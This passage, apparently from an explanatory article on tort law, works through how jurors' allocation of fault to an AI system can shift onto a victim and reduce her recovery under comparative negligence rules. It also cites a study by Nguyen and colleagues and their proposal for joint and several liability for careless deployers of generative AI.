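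Suppose a woman loses $100,000, and a juror's first instinct is to assign 35% of the fault to her, 35% to the company and 30% to its AI. If the AI's whole share passes to the company, she recovers $65,000. If 20 points of it pass to her instead, she is 55% at fault and recovers $45,000, or nothing in a state like Florida that bars claims by people more than half at fault. California's ban on blaming the machine would not prevent this, because it restricts what defendants can argue, not how jurors divide fault among people. Jurors may not correct for it either, since Nguyen and colleagues found that participants who learned about such thresholds rarely moved a party across one.

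Real jurors hear experts and deliberate for hours, so the effect might be smaller in court. Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for everyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI. A victim could then collect from the company the share of a user who cannot pay. This would not help when the blame shifts to the victim, because the court deducts the victim's own share first.
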